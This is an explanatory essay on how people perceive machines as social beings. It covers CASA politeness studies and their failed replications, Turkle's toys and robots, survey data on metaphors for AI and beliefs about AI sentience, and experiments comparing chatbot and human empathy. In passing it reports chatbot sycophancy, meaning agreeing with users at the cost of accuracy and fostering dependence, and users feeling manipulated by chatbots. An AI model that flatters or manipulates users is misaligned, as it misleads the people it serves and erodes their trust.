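### Automatic habit or real belief?

Whether we can learn anything about people's folk theories from such behaviour depends on what causes it. Reeves and Nass thought it was automatic. They argued that for nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain evolved to respond socially to anything similar enough. People can override this response by reminding themselves that they are using a tool, but this takes effort, and they tend not to when tired or busy.

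Nass and Moon called the behaviour "mindless" in 2000. They meant that people follow a familiar social script, like the one for ordering a beer in a bar, and overlook the signs that it doesn't suit a computer. If they were right, someone who is polite to a computer may still sincerely believe that computers have no feelings.

The rival explanation is mindful anthropomorphism, in which people think about a machine and conclude that it has human characteristics. In that case, their manners do reflect their beliefs. Nass had used the word anthropomorphism for his results in a Stanford talk, *Computers Are Social Actors* (1992). Four years later he and Reeves rejected it, but by then they defined it as the mistaken belief that an object is human. Hardly anyone believes that about a computer. Thinking that a machine might be annoyed is much less strange, and one of their anecdotes suggests that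 some users did. When a programming error made an animated character vanish from a screen, the designers noticed that users were disturbed because they thought it had left in anger.

The participants' denials fit the explanation that they acted mindlessly, but do not prove it. Someone who had been deliberately kind to a computer might be too embarrassed to tell a scientist. The flattery result could also mean only that people enjoy pleasant words wherever they come from.

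*The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users' Social Response to Emerging Technologies* (2022), from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, describes an experiment in which Kun Xu and two colleagues presented people with technologies ranging from books and televisions to smartwatches and smart speakers. Mindless processing explained people's social responses better than mindful processing did. But people needn't always respond in the same way, and *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (Lombard and Xu, 2021) treats the two mechanisms as complementary. A driver may snap at a navigation system without thinking, and then decide on reflection that it has a personality.

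Gambino and colleagues agree that people often act without thinking, but suspect that they have learned separate scripts for machines over decades of practice. On this account, someone who gives a smart speaker a three-word order is following a habit they use with machines but not with other people. If so, the effects that Nass measured should weaken as machines become familiar.

### What happened when others repeated the experiment

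The finding that people are polite to computers was famous long before anyone checked it properly. *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the version published in 1999. It records that attempt, by Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), as failed.

The study used a humanoid robot, Pepper, which ought to have encouraged politeness. At a military university in Munich, 107 students each chatted with Pepper for about a minute and a half about topics such as pets and favourite colours, while a hidden operator selected its lines. They then rated Pepper aloud, answering questions from Pepper itself, a smaller robot or a tablet computer. Pepper's average likability on a five-point scale was about the same when it asked the questions (3.05) as when the tablet did (3.09).

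Leichtmann and Nitsch left open the possibility that people are sometimes polite to machines. They calculated that they would have needed about 222 participants to detect an effect of typical size for social psychology, and they thought the chat might have been too agreeable to call for tact. But the original experiments had only about ten people in each group, and a study that small is likely to exaggerate any effect it finds.

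Evidence from phones is mixed too. Gambino and colleagues count a 2018 smartphone experiment by Carolus and others among the studies that support CASA. But in the comparison closest to the original, the 108 participants rated a phone no differently whether they answered on that phone or on another one supplied by the researchers. They were more critical only when they answered on their own phones.

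*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) is the closest replication. Heyselaar followed the published scripts with 132 participants at a Dutch university. The experiment used an ordinary desktop computer that displayed text, called itself "this computer" and never suggested that it had emotions. The second computer was in the next room.

| Study | Score on the same computer | Score on a different computer | Spread of answers, same / different |
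|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 5.6 | 4.5 | 2.0 / 2.5 |
| Heyselaar | 5.7 | 5.7 | 2.2 / 2.1 |

Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to new technology and stop once they are used to it. She infers this from findings that children learn more from a robot tutor at first, but that the benefit diminishes after three weeks, and that people who talked repeatedly to a chatbot called Mitsuku found it less likeable each time. In the early 1990s, even experienced users mostly wrote documents and e-mail, and they had rarely used a computer that commented on its own work.

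The scores do not fit this explanation well. If people had merely stopped being polite, the rating given on the same computer should have fallen to the level of the honest rating given on the other computer. Instead it stayed where it was, and the rating on the other computer rose to match it. Comparing the two samples is risky, because Dutch students in 2022 may have enjoyed the session more than Stanford students had. But the same pattern would also appear if people were now polite to both machines. Heyselaar raises this possibility, since people used to cloud services may assume that one computer can see what they type on another.

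The Munich study is a more serious problem for the novelty explanation. Only 5 of the 107 students had taken part in a robot experiment before, and a talking humanoid must have been far newer to them than a text screen was to a Stanford student who could program. Yet they showed no detectable politeness effect. It seems at least as likely that chance exaggerated the original result as that the result was accurate and the effect later wore off. Neither replication tested flattery, teamwork or reciprocity.

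If Heyselaar is right, people will also stop treating chatbots socially once chatbots become ordinary. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) accepts her argument but predicts that CASA will hold for language models for now, because they are still new and give stronger social cues than desktop computers could. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that flattery by language models has both effects named in their title, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. This is consistent with the 1997 flattery experiment, but a modern chatbot tailors its agreement to what the user has written, so users may be responding to its arguments as well as its flattery.

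### Toys that needed looking after

The computers in Nass's studies gave people very little reason to imagine feelings, but in the late 1990s toy makers designed toys that encouraged people to do so. Turkle uses the term "relational artifacts" for objects that their designers present as having feelings and needs, so that people will form relationships with them.

The Tamagotchi, a craze of 1997, was a creature on a tiny screen in a plastic egg. Its owner had to feed, clean, amuse and nurse it, or it died. Parents looked after the toys during school hours, and the beeping became familiar in business meetings. Furby, a furry robot, first spoke "Furbish" and gradually switched to English. Turkle gave Furbies to 30 children of elementary school age, and most became convinced that they had taught theirs to speak. When the toys began to break, most refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby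 cured.

The older computer toys had made children argue about whether a machine could think. Turkle found that children called the newer toys "sort of alive" because they felt attached to them and imagined that the toys had feelings for them. Katherine, aged five, said of her Furby, "It likes to sleep with me." Children love dolls too, but Turkle points out that a doll leaves the child to invent its wishes, whereas these toys cried or demanded a hug.

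In a 2001 study at MIT, Turkle and her colleagues tried to dispel children's illusions about a robot by explaining how it worked, as Weizenbaum had recommended. Thirty children between 5 and 13 met Cog, a humanoid robot, and treated it as a playmate. One of its arms was broken, and they wanted to sing and dance to cheer it up. Cog's main developer then spent half an hour showing each child how it tracked eyes and copied movements, down to the instructions scrolling up a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for Cog's attention again. They may have fully understood the explanation. Turkle compares them to someone who sees a scan of a friend's brain and still treats the friend as a friend.

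The same laboratory had Kismet, the robot that adults on the internet rated about as capable of feeling as a dead person. One child made it treats out of clay, and another promised to protect it "against all evil". The difference may be due as much to setting as to age, since the adults had read a short description while the children saw a moving face. In Massachusetts nursing homes, Turkle also met adults who grew fond of robots. Jonathan, who was 74, kept a robot baby doll in his room and wished it were cleverer, because he would rather discuss his problems with a robot than with a person. Like ELIZA's users, he liked the machine partly for what it lacked. "The robot wouldn't criticize me," he said.

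### Where adults drew the line

Adults with talking software on their phones still tended to describe computers as logical and unfeeling. *Ontological Boundaries Between Humans and Computers and the Implications for Human-Machine Communication* (Guzman, 2020) analysed interviews with 73 American adults. Guzman approached most of them in public places in a large Midwestern city. Some interviews were about voice assistants such as Apple's Siri, and others were about software that writes news stories. She asked all the participants how humans and computers differ.

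Emotion and intelligence came up equally often, each in 44% of interviews. Autonomy came up in 26%, the fact that people make computers in 18%, and the idea that computers are tools in 14%. More than half of the interviewees gave at least two answers. Those who mentioned intelligence disagreed about whether humans or computers had more of it, while those who mentioned emotion generally said that humans have it. The question was open-ended, so the 56% who did not mention emotion did not necessarily think computers have it. Guzman's interviewees were mostly urban and well educated, so the percentages are not national estimates.

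Even those who agreed that computers have no emotions disagreed about whether this was a strength. Amy thought machines were better at hard decisions because they saw everything "through the constant lens of logic and rationality". Devon thought the same quality made them dangerous. In the Bible, King Solomon proposes cutting a disputed baby in half to find out which woman is its real mother, and Devon thought a computer would actually cut the baby.

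Siri had begun to complicate the picture of computers as purely logical. Rosa said it was "kind of like bridging the line between technology and human emotions", because it responded to her jokes, though it missed sarcasm. She found this weird but enjoyable. Brad was firmer and called any emotion a machine conveyed "perceived emotion". Nicki used Siri to check what people told her, because she thought computers knew more and made fewer errors. She trusted Siri as a logical machine, even though she called it "her", as she might a conversational partner.

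Adults were confiding in a program in the 1960s, decades before many of them would say that a machine might feel anything. Most of Guzman's interviewees still would not say so. Recent chatbots therefore cannot have introduced the habit of treating computers socially. The habit may not even have grown, since the best-known laboratory evidence for it did not replicate with modern computers. If the public has moved from one picture to the other, the change should show up in what people believe about machines, which polls can measure.

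## How far has the public's picture of machines changed since ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The best way to find out whether it changed how people think of machines would be to ask the same questions before and after that date, but few researchers had started early enough. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is an exception, having asked Americans since 2021 whether any machine can already feel. A second project collected people's own descriptions of AI month by month. Its data are richer but begin in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. The descriptions became more human-like over time, while the share of AIMS respondents who believed that a machine could already feel hardly changed.

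### Twelve thousand metaphors

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. Participants completed a sentence that began "AI is like" and gave a reason. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people a month from May 2023 to August 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Technical problems left four of those 16 months without data. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, discarded 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's, and ended up with 11,790 valid metaphors from 12,933 participants.

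People can express views through metaphors that they wouldn't give in answer to a direct question. Those who were polite to computers in Reeves and Nass's experiments denied it afterwards, and someone who denies that a chatbot is anything like a person may still compare it to a friend.

Software grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers then merged the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors. Eight of them show the main pattern.

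| AI is like... | Share of metaphors | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | 10% | No clear trend |
| A brain | 10% | No clear trend |
| A search engine | 9% | Fell |
| An assistant | 8% | Rose |
| A robot | 8% | Rose |
| A computer | 7% | Fell |
| A teacher | 3% | Rose |
| A friend | 2% | Rose |

Nearly eighty years after journalists called ENIAC a brain, people still compared AI to a brain about as often as to anything else. For some, the comparison also kept its old meaning. One participant compared AI to a human brain without the distracting information and added, "It also operates without emotions." Comparisons to friends and teachers, which best fit the picture of a conversational partner, made up only about one answer in twenty.

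### Scoring a metaphor by its pronoun

To measure how human-like a metaphor was, Cheng and colleagues used a language model that predicts missing words. They hid the word "AI" and had the model calculate the probability (P) that each of three pronouns would fill the gap. The score is the logarithm of a ratio:

score = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

When "AI" is hidden in "AI is a teacher", the candidates are "He is a teacher", "She is a teacher" and "It is a teacher". In an invented example, the model gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05. The ratio is 0.50 divided by 0.05, or 10, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 2.3. For "AI is a library", the probabilities might be 0.01, 0.01 and 0.40, which gives a ratio of 0.05 and a score of about −3.0. A score above zero means that "he" and "she" together are more likely than "it". The researchers counted every such metaphor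 as human-like, no matter how high it scored, and reported the percentage of metaphors that were.

This method produces some odd results. Comparisons with animals ranked among the more human-like, presumably because English speakers often call a dog "he". Comparisons with a brain ranked in the lower half because hardly anyone calls a brain "he" or "she", even though people who made them were often crediting AI with human-level thinking. So the score is a poor guide to whether people think a machine can reason, and comes closer to measuring whether they describe AI as someone or something.

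Myra Cheng and three other researchers had designed the score for *AnthroScore* (2024), a study of how scientists and journalists write. They found that research papers had increasingly described machines in human terms over 15 years, and that news headlines did so more than the papers they reported on. Headline writers in 1946 had also made machines sound more human than the engineers did.

The 2025 study used a different method for warmth and competence, based on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The researchers took words that earlier work had classified as warm or cold and subtracted the average embedding of the cold words from that of the warm ones. This gave them a direction running from cold to warm. They then scored each metaphor between −1 and 1, depending on how closely its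 embedding lined up with that direction. The researchers scored competence the same way.

By this measure, "a wise old friend" was warm and competent, and "Shoddy thief" was neither. One participant wrote that AI was a computer predicting the next word and had no understanding. This scored as cold and incompetent, though it is a fair short description of a language model's basic operation. The scores reflect the associations of the words people chose, which can differ from what they thought of the machine.

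### Warmer, more human-like and less competent

Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth rose by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. The 34% is a relative increase. A 34% rise from 22%, for example, would end at about 29%, a gain of seven percentage points. On the paper's chart, the monthly share of human-like metaphors runs roughly between 20% and 30%, so most metaphors were still not human-like in August 2024.

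The warmth scores were also low, at roughly 0.08 to 0.10 on a scale that goes up to 1. A 41% rise from 0.07 would end just short of 0.10. A percentage is an awkward way to describe such a change because the zero point depends on which words were on the lists. We can safely conclude only that people's language became somewhat warmer.

Comparisons with a computer declined most steadily, with a correlation with time of −0.92, where −1 would be a perfectly even fall. Comparisons with a search engine also declined (−0.63), while those with a teacher and with a friend grew (0.75 each). This shift probably explains much of the fall in competence scores. Computers and search engines score high on competence and friends score only in the middle, so the average drops when people switch from the first two to friends, even if nobody has concluded that AI is getting worse.

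The people who gave these answers may not have changed their minds. In May 2023, someone who had never used a chatbot might have heard "AI" and thought of a large computer or a robot in a film. By August 2024 more people had used a chatbot, and it was the obvious example of AI. If people were describing a different machine, their metaphors would change even though their opinion of each machine stayed the same. The researchers also did not ask what a computer is like, and someone who calls ChatGPT a friend may still think of his spreadsheet as he did before.

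The trends for warmth (0.62) and competence (−0.60) are also barely statistically significant, because with only 12 monthly averages a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 in either direction to pass the usual test. The trend for human-likeness (0.80) passes easily. The last month of data came after a three-month gap. Different people answered each month, so the study can't show how any one person's views changed, and all of them lived in the United States.

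The researchers checked that their participants matched the population in gender, ethnicity, education and age, but people who take surveys on Prolific may differ in other ways. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (2026), Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis report giving the AIMS questionnaire in late 2024 to 1,510 Prolific users and to a second group of 1,099 adults, recruited through Ipsos and other survey panels to match the census more closely. Of the Prolific users, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the second group. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions, and neither demographics nor experience with AI reliably explained the differences.

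Prolific users have much more experience of AI than the rest of the country, which is a bigger problem for Cheng and colleagues' estimate of how human-like the public thinks AI is than for the trend they found. The trend would still hold for the country if Prolific users changed at the same pace as everyone else. But they may well have taken up chatbots sooner, in which case their language could have shifted sooner too.

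### Which metaphors went with trust?

Cheng and colleagues also measured how much each participant trusted AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often the participant used AI tools together accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors brought this to 15%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence brought it to 21%. Knowing a person's metaphor therefore helps predict how much she trusts AI, but most of the variation has other causes.

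Frequency of use predicted trust most strongly, and warmth and competence each predicted it about as well. Human-likeness also predicted trust, but less well. People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more than their other answers would suggest. Those who compared it to a thief trusted it less, even though a thief is as human as a friend. They chose this comparison because they thought AI had stolen other people's writing and art, or was about to steal their jobs.

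The conversational-partner picture combines human-likeness with warmth, but the two were only weakly correlated in individual answers (r = 0.17), with each accounting for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Women's metaphors were more human-like than men's but less warm, and women trusted AI less. A rise in human-like language therefore does not by itself show that people feel more warmly toward machines.

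These results don't show that metaphors cause trust. People who already trust AI will probably choose a flattering comparison, and regular use may affect both their trust and their choice of metaphor. Participants also wrote their metaphor before answering the questions about trust, and someone who has just called AI a thief may feel obliged to give answers that match.

### How many people think a machine can feel?

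The nonprofit Sentience Institute started the AIMS survey in late 2021, with 1,232 adults, to learn how Americans regard AI systems, especially sentient ones, meaning systems that can have good or bad experiences. The researchers recruit each sample to match the census in age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income, and repeat the same core questions. One question is whether sentient robots or AIs already exist.

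In 2021, 18% of respondents believed that sentient machines exist, according to the Sentience Institute. In late 2024, after two years of ChatGPT, the figure was 17%, as Pauketat and colleagues reported. With samples of this size, the real change could be anywhere from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of about two. If the belief had grown by a third, as the share of human-like metaphors did in less time, it would have reached 24%, and the survey would very probably have detected the increase.

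In 2021, a year before the public could use ChatGPT, almost a fifth of Americans already believed that sentient machines existed. Some may have been thinking of voice assistants or robots, or assumed that a laboratory had secretly built one. Someone who saw only the 17% from 2024 could easily have attributed it to chatbots.

Among the Prolific users, who had much more experience with AI, only 11% thought that sentient AI existed, while 64% said it did not. But across the two groups, people who more often read or watched material about AI tended to show more moral concern for it. Familiarity with AI does not seem to shift everyone's views in the same direction, and the low figure on Prolific may be due to something unmeasured about its users rather than to their experience with AI.

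The survey's 2026 results give no sign that the public has come to see machines as fellow creatures. Gault (2026), in *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, reported that 63% agreed that AI deserves to be treated with respect, down from about 75% in 2021. Fear of AI had grown over the same period. Almost 70% agreed that most people who are important to them think robots and AIs cannot have feelings. Because this last statement is about other people's opinions, we can't tell from it how many respondents hold that view themselves. But it suggests that someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings would expect most of her friends to disagree.

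The drop in respect seems to conflict with the rise in warmth. The metaphor data end in August 2024, and attitudes could have worsened afterwards. People may also have had different things in mind. A participant who calls AI an assistant is usually describing something they have used, while the AIMS questions are largely about sentient machines, which most respondents don't think exist. A user can find a chatbot pleasant and still dislike the idea of a machine with feelings.

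### Why polls give such different answers

An often-cited study seems to contradict the AIMS survey, which found that only about one in six respondents believed any AI was sentient. Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans to rate how capable ChatGPT was of subjective experience, from 1 ("clearly not an experiencer") to 100 ("clearly an experiencer"). About two thirds chose a number above 1. Even a rating of 2 counts toward that figure, so it doesn't show that most Americans think ChatGPT is conscious.

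Much of the gap comes from how the two studies record doubt. A person who thinks it very unlikely that ChatGPT feels anything, but isn't certain, might choose 5 out of 100 and be counted among the two thirds. The AIMS question offers "yes", "no" and "not sure", and the same person would probably answer "no" or "not sure".

| Do sentient robots or AIs exist? (late 2024) | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
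| Sample matched to the census | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| Prolific users | 11% | 64% | 25% |

In the sample matched to the census, 55% of people answered "yes" or "not sure", which is not so far from two thirds, given that the studies used different wording and different samples. From the same row of the table, one could accurately report either that 83% of Americans do not believe in sentient AI or that most do not rule it out. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) took the first approach, reporting that most people do not believe current systems have subjective experience, but added that the public does not rule it out for the future.

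When Pauketat and colleagues asked whether sentient AI was possible, 35% of the census-matched sample said yes, twice as many as thought it already existed. The Prolific users were less likely than the census-matched sample to think it existed, but a larger share (41%) thought it was possible.

People's answers also depend on what they compare the machine with. Ladak and colleagues' respondents rated ChatGPT's feelings level with a rock's, but they had the rock as an obvious example of something that feels nothing. When a question mentions only ChatGPT and offers a hundred-point scale, it is easy to report at least a little feeling.

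Even the word "AI" is unclear. In the census-matched sample, 70% said they owned a smart device, but only 29% said they owned an AI or robotic device, although many smart devices include a voice assistant. Only 29% said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI. Yet a few months later, in early 2025, an Elon University survey found that 52% of American adults used large language models. The two surveys used different samples, which may account for part of the difference. But some people who type questions into ChatGPT every week may think of it as looking something up rather than having a conversation.

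### Looking things up and keeping company

Use of chatbots has grown much faster than belief that they have feelings. Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) found that 65% of American adults surveyed in May 2026 had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52%. Users said the models helped them learn new things and gave them better advice than they might have had from family or friends. But 22% of users had felt manipulated by a chatbot. Few people would say that of a calculator, so these users, at least, seem to have thought of the chatbot as something that can influence people.

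If people were starting to see computers as conversational partners instead of logical machines, we would expect the change to appear first among the young, who have had chatbots for much of their adolescence. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

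A third is a large share for something so new, but the young people who use AI for company have not stopped using it to look things up. Since 82% of the sample had used it to look things up and 33% for company, at least 15% must have done both. That is almost half of those who had used it for company, and the real proportion is probably much higher.

Asking a machine for advice could fit either picture. A student who asks which of two phones has the longer battery life wants a logical machine. If he asks whether to forgive his girlfriend, he may want a friend's sympathy, or he may want a verdict from something that has no stake in the matter and won't tell anyone. Gallup's figure includes all of these requests, and an adviser valued for being impartial would be much like Asimov's Multivac.

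In most countries, young people with an AI companion were more likely to rate the quality of the relationship as medium than as high or low, though almost half of those in Australia rated it high, compared with 12% in Poland. Around 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI makes people lonelier, or something else explains both.

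Young people in the United States, Canada and Britain weren't especially keen on AI either. Only 20% used it daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil, and nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month. In Cheng and colleagues' American sample, people over 38 were more likely to compare AI to a friend, while younger people were more likely to compare it to a search engine. The new picture therefore isn't simply the result of a new generation growing up with chatbots.

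The evidence suggests that people have mostly added a new picture of machines to the older one rather than replaced it. Fewer people now compare AI to a computer or a search engine, but comparisons to tools and brains have held steady, and most young people still go to AI for information. Companionship and sympathy are mainly new uses for machines, and people judge machines by different standards in those roles. Lee found something similar in 1963, when one attitude to computers did not predict the other.

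Opinion may also be splitting in ways the average doesn't show. Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the AIMS researchers, told Gault that he expects a growing divide between people who care for AI and those who oppose it outright. The national figure for belief in sentient machines could stay flat if a minority became more attached to its chatbots while others became more hostile. Only a study that surveys the same people repeatedly could show whether this is happening.

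Many people don't seem to feel they have to choose between the pictures. One participant in the metaphor study compared AI to a robot that tries to think but has no feelings. Another, whose answer the researchers classed as "friend", described a genius you could ask almost anything, "but who doesn't have a high emotional capacity".

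## Why do chatbots seem to have feelings?

People who say a chatbot feels nothing can still leave a conversation with the impression that it was sorry for them. Some of that impression comes from the users, who have spent their lives working out what other people feel. The rest comes from the software, which developers train on human writing and then adjust to what people like.

### Three reasons to see a person in a machine

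In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed a theory of when people anthropomorphize. Reeves and Nass had argued that people automatically treat computers as social actors, but Epley and colleagues expected anthropomorphism to vary with what people know, how much they need to understand the thing in front of them, and how much they want company.

Knowledge matters because people know more about being human than about being anything else, and they use that knowledge to make sense of other things that seem to act. The theory predicts that they will do this more when something reminds them of a person. An article about Epley's research from his business school, Chicago Booth, gives eyes and a voice as examples. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) tested a subtler cue by giving chatbot messages a more conversational style. People felt more strongly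 that somebody was there, which is called social presence, and liked the brand better as a result. But the style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed, and the effects were generally smaller than in the 2019 experiment that the study repeated.

People also want to predict and control what happens around them. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a later chapter by Waytz, calls this wish a major cause of anthropomorphism. If a car won't start on some mornings, its owner may call it moody, which gives her a way to think about what it will do next. The theory predicts that erratic machines will seem more human than reliable ones. *Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reported that unpredictability increases anthropomorphism.

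Chatbots are inconsistent enough that users could see them as having minds. For *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o each of 198 difficult science questions 100 times. The share of questions the model answered correctly every time was almost 18 percentage points lower than the share it answered correctly most of the time. A user who asks the same question twice and gets different answers may naturally say that the chatbot has changed its mind. The experiment measured the model's consistency, not how users interpreted it, so it shows only that the conditions for this kind of anthropomorphism exist.

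The last factor is the wish for company. The theory predicts that people who feel cut off from others will see more human qualities in things. Gallup's finding that young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness fits this, though it doesn't show which came first. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, cite surveys in which 52% of Americans aged 13 to 17 regularly used AI as a conversation partner and a third of people in the UK had used it for emotional support. Loneliness can't be the whole explanation, because many people in groups that large must have friends.

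### Where the sympathetic sentences come from

Suppose a user types that her dog died this morning. People usually answer such news with condolences, so a model trained on their writing assigns high probabilities to words like "I'm so sorry". The "I" also comes from that writing, since people write about themselves in the first person. Developers then train the model further to answer as a helpful assistant, which gives the "I" a consistent character.

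If human raters prefer a reply that acknowledges a user's grief to one that begins with the cost of cremation, training on their ratings will make the first kind more likely. The same process can teach a model to validate whatever a user feels, and it is one source of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when doing so makes answers less accurate.

Other cues come from software around the model. When a chatbot asks how last week's job interview went, it is usually because a program saved notes from the earlier conversation and added them to the text the model receives. The user may feel that somebody has been thinking about her, much as ELIZA's user might have felt when the program returned to the boyfriend. In spoken conversation, the system also produces the pauses and changes of pitch that people use to recognise emotion in one another.

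A few lines of instructions can change a chatbot's whole manner. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot with sliders for eight personality traits, including vibrancy, neuroticism and subservience. In one task, participants talked through a nightmare in which a giant talking sandwich chased them through their old high school. Each time someone sent a message, the software wrote the current slider settings into the model's instructions. The model itself stayed the same throughout.

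Participants saw the adjustable chatbot as more human-like and reported greater trust in it, even though nobody can adjust a friend's personality with sliders. This fits slightly awkwardly with the idea that people anthropomorphize to gain control, because these users already had more control than usual. But the sliders also let them build a character they liked, and because they could adjust eight traits, the study can't show which one mattered.

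### Kinder than the doctor

Readers often rate a chatbot's sympathy above a human's. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes a study in which medical professionals compared doctors' and a chatbot's answers to medical questions from an online forum, without knowing which was which. They preferred the chatbot's answers in 78.6% of 585 cases and judged them more empathetic. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison and found average empathy ratings of 3.25 for the chatbot and 2.60 for the doctors.

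Doctors answering strangers on a forum may be in a hurry, so comparing AI with them is a fairly easy test for the AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* used a harder test by including replies from trained crisis responders, and evaluators still rated the AI's replies as more compassionate.

Festor and colleagues asked which parts of empathy readers see in such texts. In their first experiment, 641 people rated advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. Humans wrote 50 of the texts, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote the other 50. Each participant rated five texts on a scale from 1 to 5.

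| What readers judged | Advice by people | Advice by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the advice | 3.58 | 4.02 |
| The author detects the friend's emotional state | 3.56 | 4.08 |
| The author wants to engage empathetically | 3.92 | 4.23 |

Readers also judged whether the author seemed to have had similar emotions or experiences. GPT-4's average on this measure was slightly lower than the human one. Readers gave it credit for noticing the friend's distress and wanting to help, but not for having experienced heartbreak itself.

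These ratings may make chatbots look better than they would to regular users. According to *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), people like AI's expressions of empathy even though they follow templates. A person who confides in a chatbot every evening will probably spot a template that someone rating only five replies may never notice.

### What the label takes away

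In these comparisons, both the wording and the author differed. Rubin and colleagues, in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), kept the source of the words constant and changed only what people believed about it. They ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, people described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds for a reply they believed was being written by either an AI or another participant. An AI wrote all the replies. People who thought a person had written theirs found it more empathic by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest but clear difference.

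In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) repeated this study at Stanford with a different model and 272 participants, and found a somewhat larger difference of 0.47 standard deviations. People who believed they had heard from an AI still rated its reply above 8 out of 10 on average. The AI label lowered ratings of how much the writer shared their feelings and cared about them, but made no reliable difference to how well they thought the writer understood them.

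The size of this penalty varies. In a study of therapy transcripts reported by PsyPost, readers rated the AI's conversations higher for empathy until they learned who had written what, and then rated the human ones much higher, even for factual correctness. Festor and colleagues found hardly any penalty. GPT-4's advice scored 4.13 for satisfaction when readers believed a person had written it and 3.91 when they believed an AI had, and the overall effect of the label was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues had chosen texts that earlier readers thought sounded human. Their participants were also judging advice to an imaginary friend, while Rubin's participants had just described something that had happened to them. People may care more about who is sympathizing when the trouble is their own.

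Wenger and colleagues asked participants to imagine themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, participants picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and the labels were true. In the first three studies, people chose the human deck between 57% and 62% of the time. But they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic, and in the first two studies they thought more effort had gone into them.

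The AI's replies were rated higher partly because of the human replies they were compared with. In those two studies, the human replies came from five undergraduate research assistants, who each wrote 40 replies to imaginary people. When the psychologists instead used human replies that earlier raters had found highly empathetic, along with some by crisis responders, the AI's lead in empathy fell from 0.83 to 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. No study of this kind compares a chatbot with an old friend who knows the person and their family.

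To see a computer as a conversational partner is to believe that it both understands and cares, and these experiments suggest that people judge the two differently. Well-chosen words are often enough to make people feel understood, but whether they feel cared for also depends on who or what they think wrote the words. The AI label lowers their ratings, which suggests that they don't fully accept the chatbot as a partner. Yet they still rate its sympathy 8 out of 10, which they would be unlikely to do if they saw it as only a calculator. Most seem to respond to the kindness of the reply and then mark it down when they remember that it came from a chatbot.

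### Could the appearance be accurate?

A chatbot's denial that it has feelings is no better evidence than its expressions of sympathy, because developers can train a model to say that it has feelings or that it has none.

Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether chatbots could be conscious, partly because they disagree about what consciousness requires. Some believe only living things can be conscious, which would rule out every chatbot, however well it talks. Others think the right organisation would be enough, whether in neurons or in silicon. Many of them still doubt that current language models are conscious, because the models lack features that leading theories require. A smaller group thinks some chatbots are already conscious. In 2022 Google suspended and later dismissed an engineer, Blake Lemoine, who had said its LaMDA chatbot showed signs of sentience. *The Changing Landscape*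 reports that a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist has since called current systems conscious.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* compared the opinions of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. Some respondents were asked how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience already existed or would exist by a later date.

| Median estimate | AI researchers | US public |
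|---|---|---|
| Such a system existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| One will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| One will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |

The two groups' views are closer than one might expect. The researchers' average for 2024 was 12%, far above their median, so a minority must have thought it fairly likely that such a system already existed. Because the researchers are experts on building AI, not on consciousness, and answered before the current generation of models, their estimates are better evidence of what the profession believed than of whether such a system existed.

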